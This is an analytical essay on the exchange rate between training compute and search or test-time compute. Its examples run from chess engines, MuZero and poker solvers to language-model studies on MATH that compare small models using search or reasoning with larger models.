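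Some chess programmers therefore blame the decline on the rating scale. A reply in *Doubling of time control*, the forum thread about the Komodo test, argued that more draws just mean both sides are playing more carefully. Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team, writing as lkaufman (2021) in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggested that gains wouldn't shrink on a scale that counted only wins and losses.

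Komodo's results support this only for the shorter games. Without draws, each of the first five doublings adds about 330 to 380 Elo, and each of the last two adds about 250. The gain per doubling falls by 28% overall, compared with 65% on the ordinary scale. Draws therefore explain most of the decline, but extra time also became less effective at producing wins.

The openings also affect the size of the decline. When the openings gave one side a clear advantage, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 165 Elo in 10-second games and 164 in 60-second games. With more balanced openings, its lead was 108 Elo in the shorter games and 72 in the longer ones. Hex has no draws, so draws can't shrink the rating gaps Jones measured.

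Perfect play also sets an upper limit on the gains. Suppose perfect chess leads to a draw, and an engine draws 90% of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 55%, a lead of 35 Elo, so more search can improve the engine's result against it by at most that much. Top engines already draw nearly all their games against each other from balanced openings, particularly in longer games. Lanc, also in *Doubling of time control*, summarised an S-shaped curve, with an upper limit, that had been fitted to the Komodo results. In the same discussion, Kai Laskos guessed that Komodo would stop gaining from extra time at around 3,700 to 3,800 on CCRL, a widely used rating list.

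There is weaker evidence for a further explanation, that deeper search changes the engine's choice of move less often. When Hyatt and Newborn tested the program Crafty on 347 positions, each extra ply between 9 and 14 still changed its preferred move about 15% to 17% of the time, and the rate had almost stopped falling. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% in his own program, DarkThought, up to 16 plies. If the gains shrink while the rate of changes stays level, the average change must be worth less. Many late changes could be between two moves that both hold a draw.

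### What self-play adds

Most of these figures come from an engine playing against itself, which probably exaggerates the value of search. The two copies evaluate positions in the same way and differ only in how much they search. The deeper copy can find tactics that the other misses, and the other rarely exploits its weaknesses because it shares them. An unrelated engine may evaluate some positions more accurately, and can win those games even against a deeper search.

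Heinz acknowledged that the true size of self-play gains was unresolved, but considered self-play the best method available. Measuring by self-play doesn't always change the result much. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates many engines, Stockfish 17 is 113 Elo ahead of Stockfish 14 in short games and 61 ahead in longer ones. Direct matches between the two versions, played from balanced openings, gave similar leads of 108 and 72. The comparison is rough because the time limits may differ, and it concerns a change of software rather than a doubling of search.

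### Better software or longer search

The matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 also give a kind of exchange rate between newer software and more time. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead with the less balanced openings.

| Time given to Stockfish 14 | Lead in 10-second games | Lead in 60-second games |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Stockfish 17 | 165 Elo | 164 Elo |
| 4 times | 42 Elo | 88 Elo |
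| 6 times | 7 Elo | 63 Elo |
| 8 times | −18 Elo | 46 Elo |

The Stockfish project concludes that Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in the fast games, and about 16 times as much in the slower ones. The first figure falls within the measured range, but the second is an extrapolation, because the tests stopped at 8 times, with Stockfish 17 still ahead by 46 Elo. The last doubling, from 4 to 8 times, reduced the lead by 42 Elo, so another doubling of the same value would remove nearly all of what remained. If that doubling gained less, Stockfish 14 would need more than 16 times as much time.

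In slower games, each doubling of time gains less Elo while the software lead barely changes, so the exchange rate rises. As in Hex, the rate depends on the ratio of the software lead to the gain per doubling. For a lead of about 165 Elo, a gain of 61 per doubling gives a factor of 2^(165/61), or 6.5, and a gain of 39 gives about 19.

Kominek's comparison covers a longer period of development. He estimates that Stockfish 17.1 at depth 10, equivalent to about 8,000 positions per move, matches Stockfish 1.9.1 searching 4 million, about 500 times as many. At depth 12, or roughly 32,000 positions, it matches the old version searching 256 million, about 8,000 times as many. The two versions use different amounts of computation per position, so these are not ratios of computation.

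The factors of 6 and 16 don't measure the same thing as the rate of 15 in Hex. The Hex rate applies to a tenfold change in training compute, and the Stockfish project doesn't report how much compute went into either version. Its developers also changed the rules for pruning and searching, and kept the changes that performed well in tests, which typically take tens of thousands of games. In the release announcement for version 17, they describe open data from the Leela project as essential for training Stockfish's networks, so a full account of the training compute would have to include part of Leela's.

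A comparison within Stockfish 13 comes closer to isolating the effect of training. *Stockfish and Lc0* tested this version with its neural network and with the older hand-built evaluation. In very long searches, the network version reached the same rating with a sixteenth as many positions. It took about twice as long per position, so it needed about an eighth of the computing time. Below roughly 700 positions per move, the hand-built evaluation was equally good or better. The comparison includes only one trained network, so it can't show how much search a tenfold increase in training would replace.

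## Does search still pay in games when the program lacks an exact simulator?

Stockfish, Leela and Jones's Hex programs all search using the exact rules of their game. DeepMind's MuZero plays some of the same board games as AlphaZero, but it has to learn what each move leads to. Comparing the two programs shows how much of the benefit of search depends on an exact simulator.

### Searching inside a learned model

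*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program whose network has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search much as AlphaZero does, but the dynamics function produces each new node.

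Training adjusts all three parts together to bring the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities over five imagined steps closer to the results of actual play and the recommendations of search. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the real board. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the current position, so deeper in the tree it can consider illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. In practice, the network quickly learns to assign almost no probability to moves that never occur.

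In Go, searching with a learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules. MuZero trained with searches of 800 simulations, and each search took about 0.1 seconds. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long, it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. But Go has simple rules and no randomness, and MuZero had an enormous amount of practice, so its model may have been close to exact on everything that affected its choice of move.

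Search helped much less in 57 Atari video games. MuZero trained with 50 simulations per search, and its average score in play rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined a little. It played well even with a single simulation, when the network alone chooses the action. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that the network had already learned most of what search could add. If the model's errors were the main problem, giving the trained program the true simulator should make search much more useful.

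### Planning in training and planning in use

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, as part of a larger study of MuZero on eight tasks. They first removed search from different stages of training and testing. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full program 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and didn't search at test time had a median score of 46.7%. Deeper search throughout training raised the median to 90.3%, still without search at test time. Adding search at test time provided the remaining 9.7 points.

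The median hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | Simulations per move | Score with no search at test time | Effect of searching more, up to 625 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 50 | 33% | slight gain |
| 9×9 Go | 150 | 56% | not tested |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 50 | 88% | no clear effect |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 25 | 88% | slight gain |
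| Ms. Pacman | 50 | 93% | no clear effect |
| Cheetah (running) | 50 | 95% | no clear effect |
| Minipacman | 10 | 97% | loss |
| Hero | 50 | 100% | no clear effect |

Search at test time raised the win rate in Go against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, from 40% to 72%, a gain of about 235 Elo. It made no difference in Hero. Hamrick and colleagues tested larger searches on seven tasks, and the median score across them was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations than with the usual number.

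Replacing the learned model with the true simulator stopped the decline but added only about 2 points to the median. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, though the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Errors in the learned model can explain why very long searches hurt performance, but they don't explain why search added so little in most of these tasks. By the end of training, the network already chose good actions without search.

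An exact simulator also couldn't make up for poor position estimates. When the team replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the network's move probabilities, performance collapsed even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, a five-node search that tried each of the five possible actions once and picked the one with the highest estimated value did much worse than the network without search. Training had seldom covered the results of actions to which the network gave low probability, so its estimates for them were often wrong, and picking the highest value favoured overrated actions.

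The study held the number of training steps fixed, so it doesn't give an exchange rate between training and search. But its experiment with unfamiliar mazes shows a limit on how far search can replace training. Agents that had trained on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes played new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. With the true simulator, the gains were larger and scores didn't fall until 3,125 simulations. Even so, scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

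### Poker and the factor of 100,000

Poker has exact rules, but each player's cards are hidden from the others. This makes search difficult because a position no longer has a single value. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses involving scissors count double. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against this strategy, all three moves average zero points. A one-move search that uses these averages has no reason to prefer any mixture of moves, so it might choose rock 80% of the time and the others 10% each. An opponent who knows this can win an average of 0.6 points per round by always playing paper.

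Noam Brown built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and now works on reasoning at OpenAI. In a TED talk transcribed by VoiceTube, he says that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand improved his poker program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview with him, instead equate one unit of test-time compute with a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger.

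The lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) give the source of Brown's plot of scaling in "a medium-sized poker game" as *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). That paper covers methods behind Libratus, the first program to defeat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its models are tables of strategies rather than neural networks. They are calculated in advance for a simplified game that groups similar card situations into "buckets" and treats each bucket as one situation. A larger model has more buckets. During play, the search calculates a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand.

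Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses per hand to a perfect opponent than optimal play would. They give it in thousandths of a big blind, a compulsory bet. The table shows results for three simplified versions of hold'em with the search method that did best in most cases.

| Game | 200 buckets, no search | 2,000 buckets, no search | Most buckets, no search | 200 buckets with search |
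|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

In both flop games, search made a table with 200 buckets almost as hard to exploit as one with 30,000, so adding search had about the same effect as making the table roughly 100 to 150 times larger. In turn hold'em, search did far better than even the largest table, so a factor near 100,000 comes only from extending the trend well beyond the measurements. Each tenfold increase in buckets reduced exploitability by an average of 29%. At that rate, a table would need about 180,000 times as many buckets to match search, or 36 million, in a game with only 55 million distinct card situations for each sequence of bets. A table that large would hardly simplify the game, so it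 would probably be much less exploitable than the trend predicts, which would make the true factor smaller.

The comparison also doesn't give an exchange rate like the one in Hex, because it varies the number of buckets in the tables rather than the number of training operations. Looking up a move in a table takes almost no computation, so 20 seconds of search is an enormous increase in test-time compute, and any exchange rate would have to account for the size of that increase.

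Search was still very valuable in poker. Brown's earlier program Claudico lost to professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, and Libratus beat them two years later. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores. But Libratus and Pluribus also used better training algorithms, so search doesn't account for all of the improvement. Brown described the search methods used in poker and Go as "relatively domain specific" in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview from before OpenAI released its reasoning models.

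Search can also make a poker program much easier to exploit. The simplest method, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe, assumes that the opponent has followed the precalculated strategy up to the point where the search begins. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, this method increased exploitability from 41 to 397.

A coin game from the same paper shows how this happens. Player 1 sees how a coin lands, then either sells it or makes Player 2 guess the side. Selling earns Player 1 an average of $0.50 if the coin is heads and loses an average of $0.50 if it is tails. If Player 2 guesses, Player 1 loses $1 when the guess is right and wins $1 when it is wrong. Suppose the precalculated strategy has Player 1 ask for a guess 75% of the time with heads and 50% with tails. Then 60% of the coins Player 2 has to guess are heads, so an unsafe search has Player 2 always guess heads. Player 1 can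 respond by selling every head and asking for a guess only with tails, which earns an average of $0.75 per game. If Player 2 had guessed heads 25% of the time, Player 1 could at best have broken even. Safe methods avoid this error by accounting for what the opponent could have gained by acting differently earlier.

### When looking deeper makes play worse

In the early 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which searching deeper led to worse moves, even though the program knew the rules exactly. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) traces this effect, called lookahead pathology, to work by Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl. In those early games, each final position was a win or a loss independently of the others, so a position's neighbours gave no information about its value.

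Suppose a program must choose between move A, which wins, and move B, which loses. It estimates whether a position is won or lost with 90% accuracy, and its errors are independent. If both moves look equally good, it picks one at random. When it judges the positions right after A and B, it chooses the correct move 90% of the time.

Now let it look one ply further, where the opponent has two replies to each move. Move A is winning, so both replies leave the program with a won position. It will recognise A as a win only if it judges both positions correctly, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose that only one of the replies to B refutes it. The program will mistake B for a win if it misjudges the position after that reply and correctly judges the other one as won, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With random choices between ties, the chance of choosing A is

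½ × (1 + 0.81 − 0.09) = 0.86

so the deeper search has made the choice worse. The table extends the example by another ply, assuming that only one of the program's own moves wins in each won position.

| Extra plies of search | Correct choices with 2 moves per position | Correct choices with 10 moves per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 65% |
| 2 | 83% | 61% |

If the opponent has ten replies to A, the program has to judge all ten resulting positions correctly to see that A wins, and a single error makes A look like a loss. Errors are therefore more likely to change the result when each position has more moves.

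Chess has many moves per position, yet engines keep getting stronger as they search deeper. One reason is that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, so an engine that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others in the same way. If all ten errors in the example occurred together, the program would still misjudge A only 10% of the time. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite earlier experiments in which correlation between neighbouring positions was enough to remove the pathology. They also describe a 2010 analysis in which Nau and colleagues found that the pathology was worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbours and an evaluation with few distinct values. Chess evaluations have many distinct values, so they can separate a slight advantage from a decisive one.

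Chess games can also end at very different depths, so a search often reaches checkmates, whose exact value is known. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), a program that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree behaved pathologically, but one that recognised them at various levels didn't.

The protection isn't complete, since Nau and colleagues found pathology in certain parts of chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan examined chess positions with Stockfish. In about 40% to 50% of them, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed the predicted winner. They built artificial games with the same sharpness, and their experiments suggest that Monte Carlo tree search can also become pathological. They proved this for the sharpest games, even with perfect position estimates, but only when the constant that controls exploration is extremely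 large. A search of 1,000 nodes would need a constant of about 8,500, while values near 1 are common. The search would then spread its effort almost evenly over good and bad moves.

### Searching with uncertain estimates

A system that relies on its own estimates should gain from more search up to some point, then level off or get worse. Search can replace training only up to that point. Better estimates should move the point further out, as the true simulator did in the unfamiliar mazes.

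How a system searches should matter, as well as how much it searches. Considering many unlikely options gives it more chances to find one that it has overrated. The same risk arises when a reward model chooses among a language model's answers. Staying close to options familiar from training reduces this risk but also makes the system less likely to find a good answer that its training didn't suggest.

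Exact checks should extend the useful range of search even if they cover only some steps, much as recognising early wins removed the pathology in Abramson's program. Without such checks, independent errors can multiply as the search grows, while shared errors are more likely to leave it stuck on the same wrong answer. In both cases the system's own score for its chosen option can keep rising, so developers need an outside measure of performance to tell when more search has stopped helping.

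## Can a small language model with more test-time compute match a larger one?

A language model working on a maths problem can usually only estimate which of its attempts are right, much as MuZero could only estimate where its moves would lead. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of training and test-time compute under these conditions in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave extra test-time compute to PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, and compared it with a model about 14 times larger on 500 questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

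### Searching for answers and revising them

The team used the extra compute in two ways. One was to search among possible solutions with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. To train it, they had PaLM continue each partial solution 16 times and recorded the fraction of continuations that reached the correct answer. The reward model learned to predict this fraction, so its scores play the same role as AlphaZero's position estimates.

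The simplest search was a version of best-of-n that adds up the scores of all samples with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Beam search instead chooses which partial solutions to keep at every step. With a budget of 64 and a width of 4, it samples 64 first steps, keeps the 16 with the highest scores, samples four continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search, which is related to Monte Carlo tree search, also generates a few further steps before it scores each step.

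Beam search beat best-of-n with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew and often became a disadvantage. On easier questions, more beam search lowered accuracy, probably because it found solutions that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute, since the part used to look ahead would have been more useful for additional attempts.

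In the other method, the model revised its own answers. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. Accuracy rose gradually over dozens of revisions, but the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The team therefore used a reward model or a majority vote to choose among all the answers the model had produced in the sequence.

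The best method depended on how hard the question was. To measure difficulty, the team sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five groups of about 100 by the share of correct answers. Easy questions did best with one long chain of revisions, and harder ones with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method separately for each group matched or slightly beat ordinary best-of-n while using a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 answers instead of 256.

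### How much thinking the saved training pays for

To compare the two models fairly, Snell and colleagues gave them the same total compute, counting training and use together as *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* does. Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and would generate T tokens over its lifetime if it answered each question once. It then uses 6ND operations for training and 2NT for answers. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text, uses M times as much for both. If the small model may use k times its original inference compute, the totals are equal when

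6ND + 2kNT = M(6ND + 2NT)

Dividing by 2NT and writing R for T/D, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term reflects the small model's lower compute per token. The second is the training compute it saves, spread over all the answers. With M = 14, the small model can use about 258 times its original inference compute when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. For a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, like Chinchilla, an R of 0.16 corresponds to about 220 million answers of 1,000 tokens, and an R of 22 to about 31 billion. With the same models and questions, changing only the expected amount of use is enough to change which model does better.

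The revised version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (2025), doubles the inference compute to include the reward model, which changes the formula to M + 1.5(M − 1)/R. It also halves the three values of R, so the small model's allowances stay at 258, 63 and 16. But it doubles the larger model's inference compute too, although that model gives a single answer and needs no reward model. Without the doubling for the larger model, the smallest allowance would fall from 16 to about 9, while the largest would barely change.

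### Which model wins

The table gives the relative difference in accuracy between the small model with revisions and the larger model. The last column converts the results to the scale Jones used for Hex.

| Questions | 258 times the inference compute | 63 times | 16 times | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +21.6% | +16.7% | +5.4% | below 2 |
| Medium | +27.8% | +3.5% | −24.3% | 2 to 7 |
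| Hard | +11.8% | −11.9% | −37.2% | 7 to 23 |

The larger model uses 14 times as much compute per token, so 16 answers from the small model take 16/14 times as much compute as one answer from the larger model, or 2.3 times as much with the reward model included. On the same basis, 63 and 258 answers take 9 and 37 times as much. These increases are measured against a 14-fold cut in training. For a tenfold cut, they become about 2, 7 and 23. On medium questions, the small model won with 7 times the test-time compute per tenfold cut in training and lost with 2 times, so the two models perform equally at a rate between 2 and 7.

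Jones's rate of 15 for Hex falls within the range for hard questions, while the rates for easy and medium questions are much lower. The ranges are rough, because a relative difference of 3.5% in groups of this size is only a few questions. Search with the process reward model did worse than revisions, and its results ranged from 19.1% better than the larger model to 52.9% worse. Search made almost no progress on the hardest fifth of the questions with any budget, so there may be no exchange rate for them.

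Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining and test-time compute can't replace each other one for one. Extra test-time compute is better for easy and medium questions, or when the model will answer relatively few questions. More pretraining is better for questions beyond the small model's abilities, or when the model will be used heavily.

### Choices that affect the comparison

The larger model gave only one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next token. It could also have generated several answers or revised them. The experiment therefore compares a curve for the small model with a single point for the larger one, whereas Jones's method needs a curve for each.

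The team increased the number of parameters but not the amount of text. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would divide a 14-fold increase in training compute about equally, with 3.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the text. A model trained that way would probably be more accurate than one with 14 times the parameters and the original amount of text, and it would use about a quarter as much compute per token. Pretraining would therefore compare better with test-time compute than it did in the experiment, especially if the model were used heavily.

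Sorting the questions by difficulty favoured the small model in two ways. First, measuring each question's difficulty took 2,048 samples, about eight times as much compute as the largest allowance, and the team left this out of the total. A method that needs less compute, such as a model that predicts difficulty from the question alone, might work nearly as well, but the team didn't try one. Second, the team grouped the questions by the small model's own success rate, so the "easy" questions are the ones that happen to suit it. Some of them could be harder for a larger model, and some of the "hard" ones easier.

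### Counting the reward model

In the revised version, Snell and colleagues replaced the reward model with majority voting, which returns the most common answer, and the larger model generally won. Voting among answers from the fine-tuned revision model could still beat it on easy and medium questions. Most of the small model's success in search therefore came from the reward model, a second trained network of the same size, whose compute belongs in the comparison.

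Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, left that compute out. They tested several families of models on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. With small budgets, the best choice was to sample many answers from a small model. As the budget grew, the small model's accuracy levelled off and larger ones overtook it. For models of up to 12 billion parameters from the Pythia family, they fitted

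log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03

where C is the compute per question and N is the best number of parameters. A tenfold increase in C calls for a model about 7 times larger but only about 1.4 times as many samples. Most of a larger budget should therefore go into a larger model, at least for someone who already has models of every size, because the formula doesn't include the compute for training them.

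Wu and colleagues also proved that the accuracy of voting levels off, because with more samples the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. This limits how far sampling can replace training, and a larger model does better at that limit only if it makes the right answer the most common one on more problems.

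Their best-known result is that Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, matched the 34-billion-parameter version with about half the compute. But a 34-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of both, and their figures appear to leave out the compute for scoring, since they list the same compute for best-of-n as for majority voting, which uses no reward model. The reward model needs about as much compute to read an answer as the larger Llemma needs to write one of the same length. If scoring were counted for both, the small model would use about 45% more compute than the large one.

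Majority voting gives a cleaner comparison. On MATH, 32 samples from the small Llemma scored 41.0%, while 8 samples from the large one scored 39.9% with 21% more compute. On GSM8K, the large model scored 84.3% and the small one 80.0%, with the large model again using 21% more compute. These results show no clear advantage for either size.

The choice of search method made more difference. Wu and colleagues designed a tree search called REBASE, which samples more continuations of the partial solutions that the reward model scores highly. With REBASE, the small Llemma reached 46.8% on MATH using about a seventh of the compute that ordinary sampling needed to reach 45.5%. Counting the reward model's compute should leave this ratio about the same, since both methods run it on all the text they generate. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than ordinary sampling at every budget, because many of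 the paths it explored never became complete answers.

### A 1B model against a 405B model

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, with up to 512 samples per question, scored 72.2% on the same 500 MATH questions. The 405-billion-parameter version scored 71.4% with a single answer to each, a difference of four questions. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 questions, the 1B model solved three and the 405B model solved seven. A 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the 405B model on both tests, scoring 75.6% on MATH and solving nine AIME questions.

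Liu and colleagues reported that the 3B model took 225 times less compute to train than the 405B model and 28% less to run. These figures also leave out the reward model's compute. The researchers tested reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the table shows how including two of these sizes would change the comparison if the reward model read each token once.

| Compute included for the 3B model | Test-time compute relative to the 405B model | Exchange rate |
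|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 0.7 times | 0.9 |
| With a 7B reward model | 2.4 times | 1.5 |
| With a 72B reward model | 18 times | 3.4 |

Even the highest of these rates is far below 15, so on these questions the small model makes up for its smaller training run with relatively little extra test-time compute. Part of the reason is that the large model again gave a single answer. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 76.8% on MATH with single answers, and the one with 72 billion scored 83.8%. When both used search, they scored 91.0% and 91.8%. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish models of these sizes.

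Some of the small model's performance also came from the reward model. The 7B Qwen model scored 91.0% with a 72B reward model and 88.0% with a 7B one. A developer who uses the larger reward model still has to train and run a 72B network, even though it only judges answers.

Liu and colleagues also report that a 7B model beat the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on AIME with a fifth of the test-time compute. Their calculation used all 671 billion of R1's parameters, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that runs only about 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those 37 billion, the 7B model used nearly four times as much test-time compute as R1, even without the reward model. The 7B model was also trained on 800,000 reasoning samples that R1 produced, so its low training figure leaves out the compute used to train R1.

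### When both models can reason

Since early 2025, developers have increasingly trained models to produce long reasoning themselves instead of searching with a separate reward model. One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons shows why. Search nearly matched this kind of training on MATH but fell far short on AIME, which is harder. An ordinary 7B Qwen model, using search and the 72B reward model, scored 91.0% on MATH and solved 11 of the 30 AIME questions. A 7B model trained on R1's reasoning, giving one answer per question, scored 92.4% and solved 19.

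In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained one copy of each to answer directly and another to reason first. A single larger model wrote both kinds of training answers to the same questions, so the copies differed only in whether they had learned to reason. The table shows their average scores on open-ended maths questions.

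| Parameters | Direct answers | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1% | 43.7% |
| 3 billion | 39.9% | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 45.0% | 66.3% |
| 14 billion | 53.6% | 74.7% |

The 3B model that reasoned first did slightly better than the 14B model that answered directly. Reasoning made answers to open-ended questions about seven times longer, so the small model used roughly 1.5 times as much compute per question. If the two base models were trained on the same amount of text, the exchange rate was about 2, similar to the rates for the easier MATH questions in 2024. But the 3B model was 19 points behind the 14B model when both reasoned. Large models now usually reason too, so the comparison with one that answers directly is less useful than it was.

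Boizard and colleagues compared models at equal compute and found that direct answers from a larger model were usually the better choice. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly for models with at least 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning made answers 10 to 15 times longer, and smaller reasoning models needed much more compute to reach the same accuracy. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B model that answered directly needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3B reasoning model with similar accuracy. That figure must cover only the final stage of training, since pretraining a 7B model takes more compute than pretraining a 3B one on the same text. Including pretraining would make the comparison more favorable to the small reasoning models.

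A broader survey was more favourable to small models. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open models on maths and science questions, with one answer per question. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less compute per question. However, the models came from different developers and dates, and newer ones tended to be more efficient, so some of the small models' success may come from better training rather than longer reasoning. Accuracy levelled off as compute increased, sooner on easy tests than on hard ones.

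Both studies found that models write more when they are wrong. In Boizard and colleagues' tests, incorrect answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones, and the gap was widest for the smallest models. A small model fails more often and uses more tokens when it does, which reduces the saving from its lower compute per token. Stopping long answers early didn't help, because the loss of accuracy cancelled out the compute saved.

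The way a model uses its extra compute still affects the comparison. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that the best method depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that studies become hard to compare when they treat longer reasoning, repeated sampling and step-by-step search as a single "budget". A small model's exchange rate therefore applies only to the method used to measure it.

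The number of operations also doesn't fully measure the time and money needed to produce a long answer. For each new token, the computer has to read stored data about all the earlier ones, and moving that data can take longer than the arithmetic. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises the studies by Snell, Wu and their colleagues for largely overlooking this. A small model that writes many more tokens than a large one can be slower and more expensive to run even when it performs fewer operations.

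## What does repeated sampling buy when answers can be checked exactly?

In the experiments on MATH, the reward model's mistakes limited how much a small model could gain from extra attempts. Some language tasks can be checked more reliably, for example by running a test suite on a program or using Lean to check a proof. These checks can determine whether an attempt succeeded, just as the rules of a game determine whether a player has won. A system can therefore keep sampling until one attempt passes and return that one. Jones's toy model of Hex works in the same way, because each player draws many numbers and keeps the highest.

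### From one problem to a whole benchmark

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of failure falls exponentially with k. If p is 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200, and 5% after 300.

For a single problem, the exchange rate can be calculated from p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, because the number of attempts needed for a given chance of success is roughly proportional to 1/p. Suppose a developer cuts training compute tenfold and keeps to 20 tokens per parameter, which leaves a model with about a third as many parameters. If p falls from 10% to 1%, the smaller model needs about ten times as many attempts, each using a third of the compute, so search compute must rise about 3-fold to make up for the cut in training. If p falls from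 10% to 0.01%, search compute must rise about 300-fold. Two problems in the same benchmark can easily differ this much.

Across a whole benchmark, the failure rate falls far more slowly. It often follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by about the same number. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the small number of problems that are extremely hard for the model. A hypothetical benchmark with three problems shows the effect.

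| Attempts per problem | Failure when p = 50% | Failure when p = 1% | Failure when p = 0.01% | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 99% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 90% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that every attempt fails drops quickly once the number of attempts passes 1/p. By then, a much harder problem accounts for most of the average failure rate, so the average falls slowly. Up to 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase solves another 15% to 20% of the benchmark. The slow decline ends once there are enough attempts to solve the hardest problem, so a lasting power law requires that there always be harder problems left to solve.

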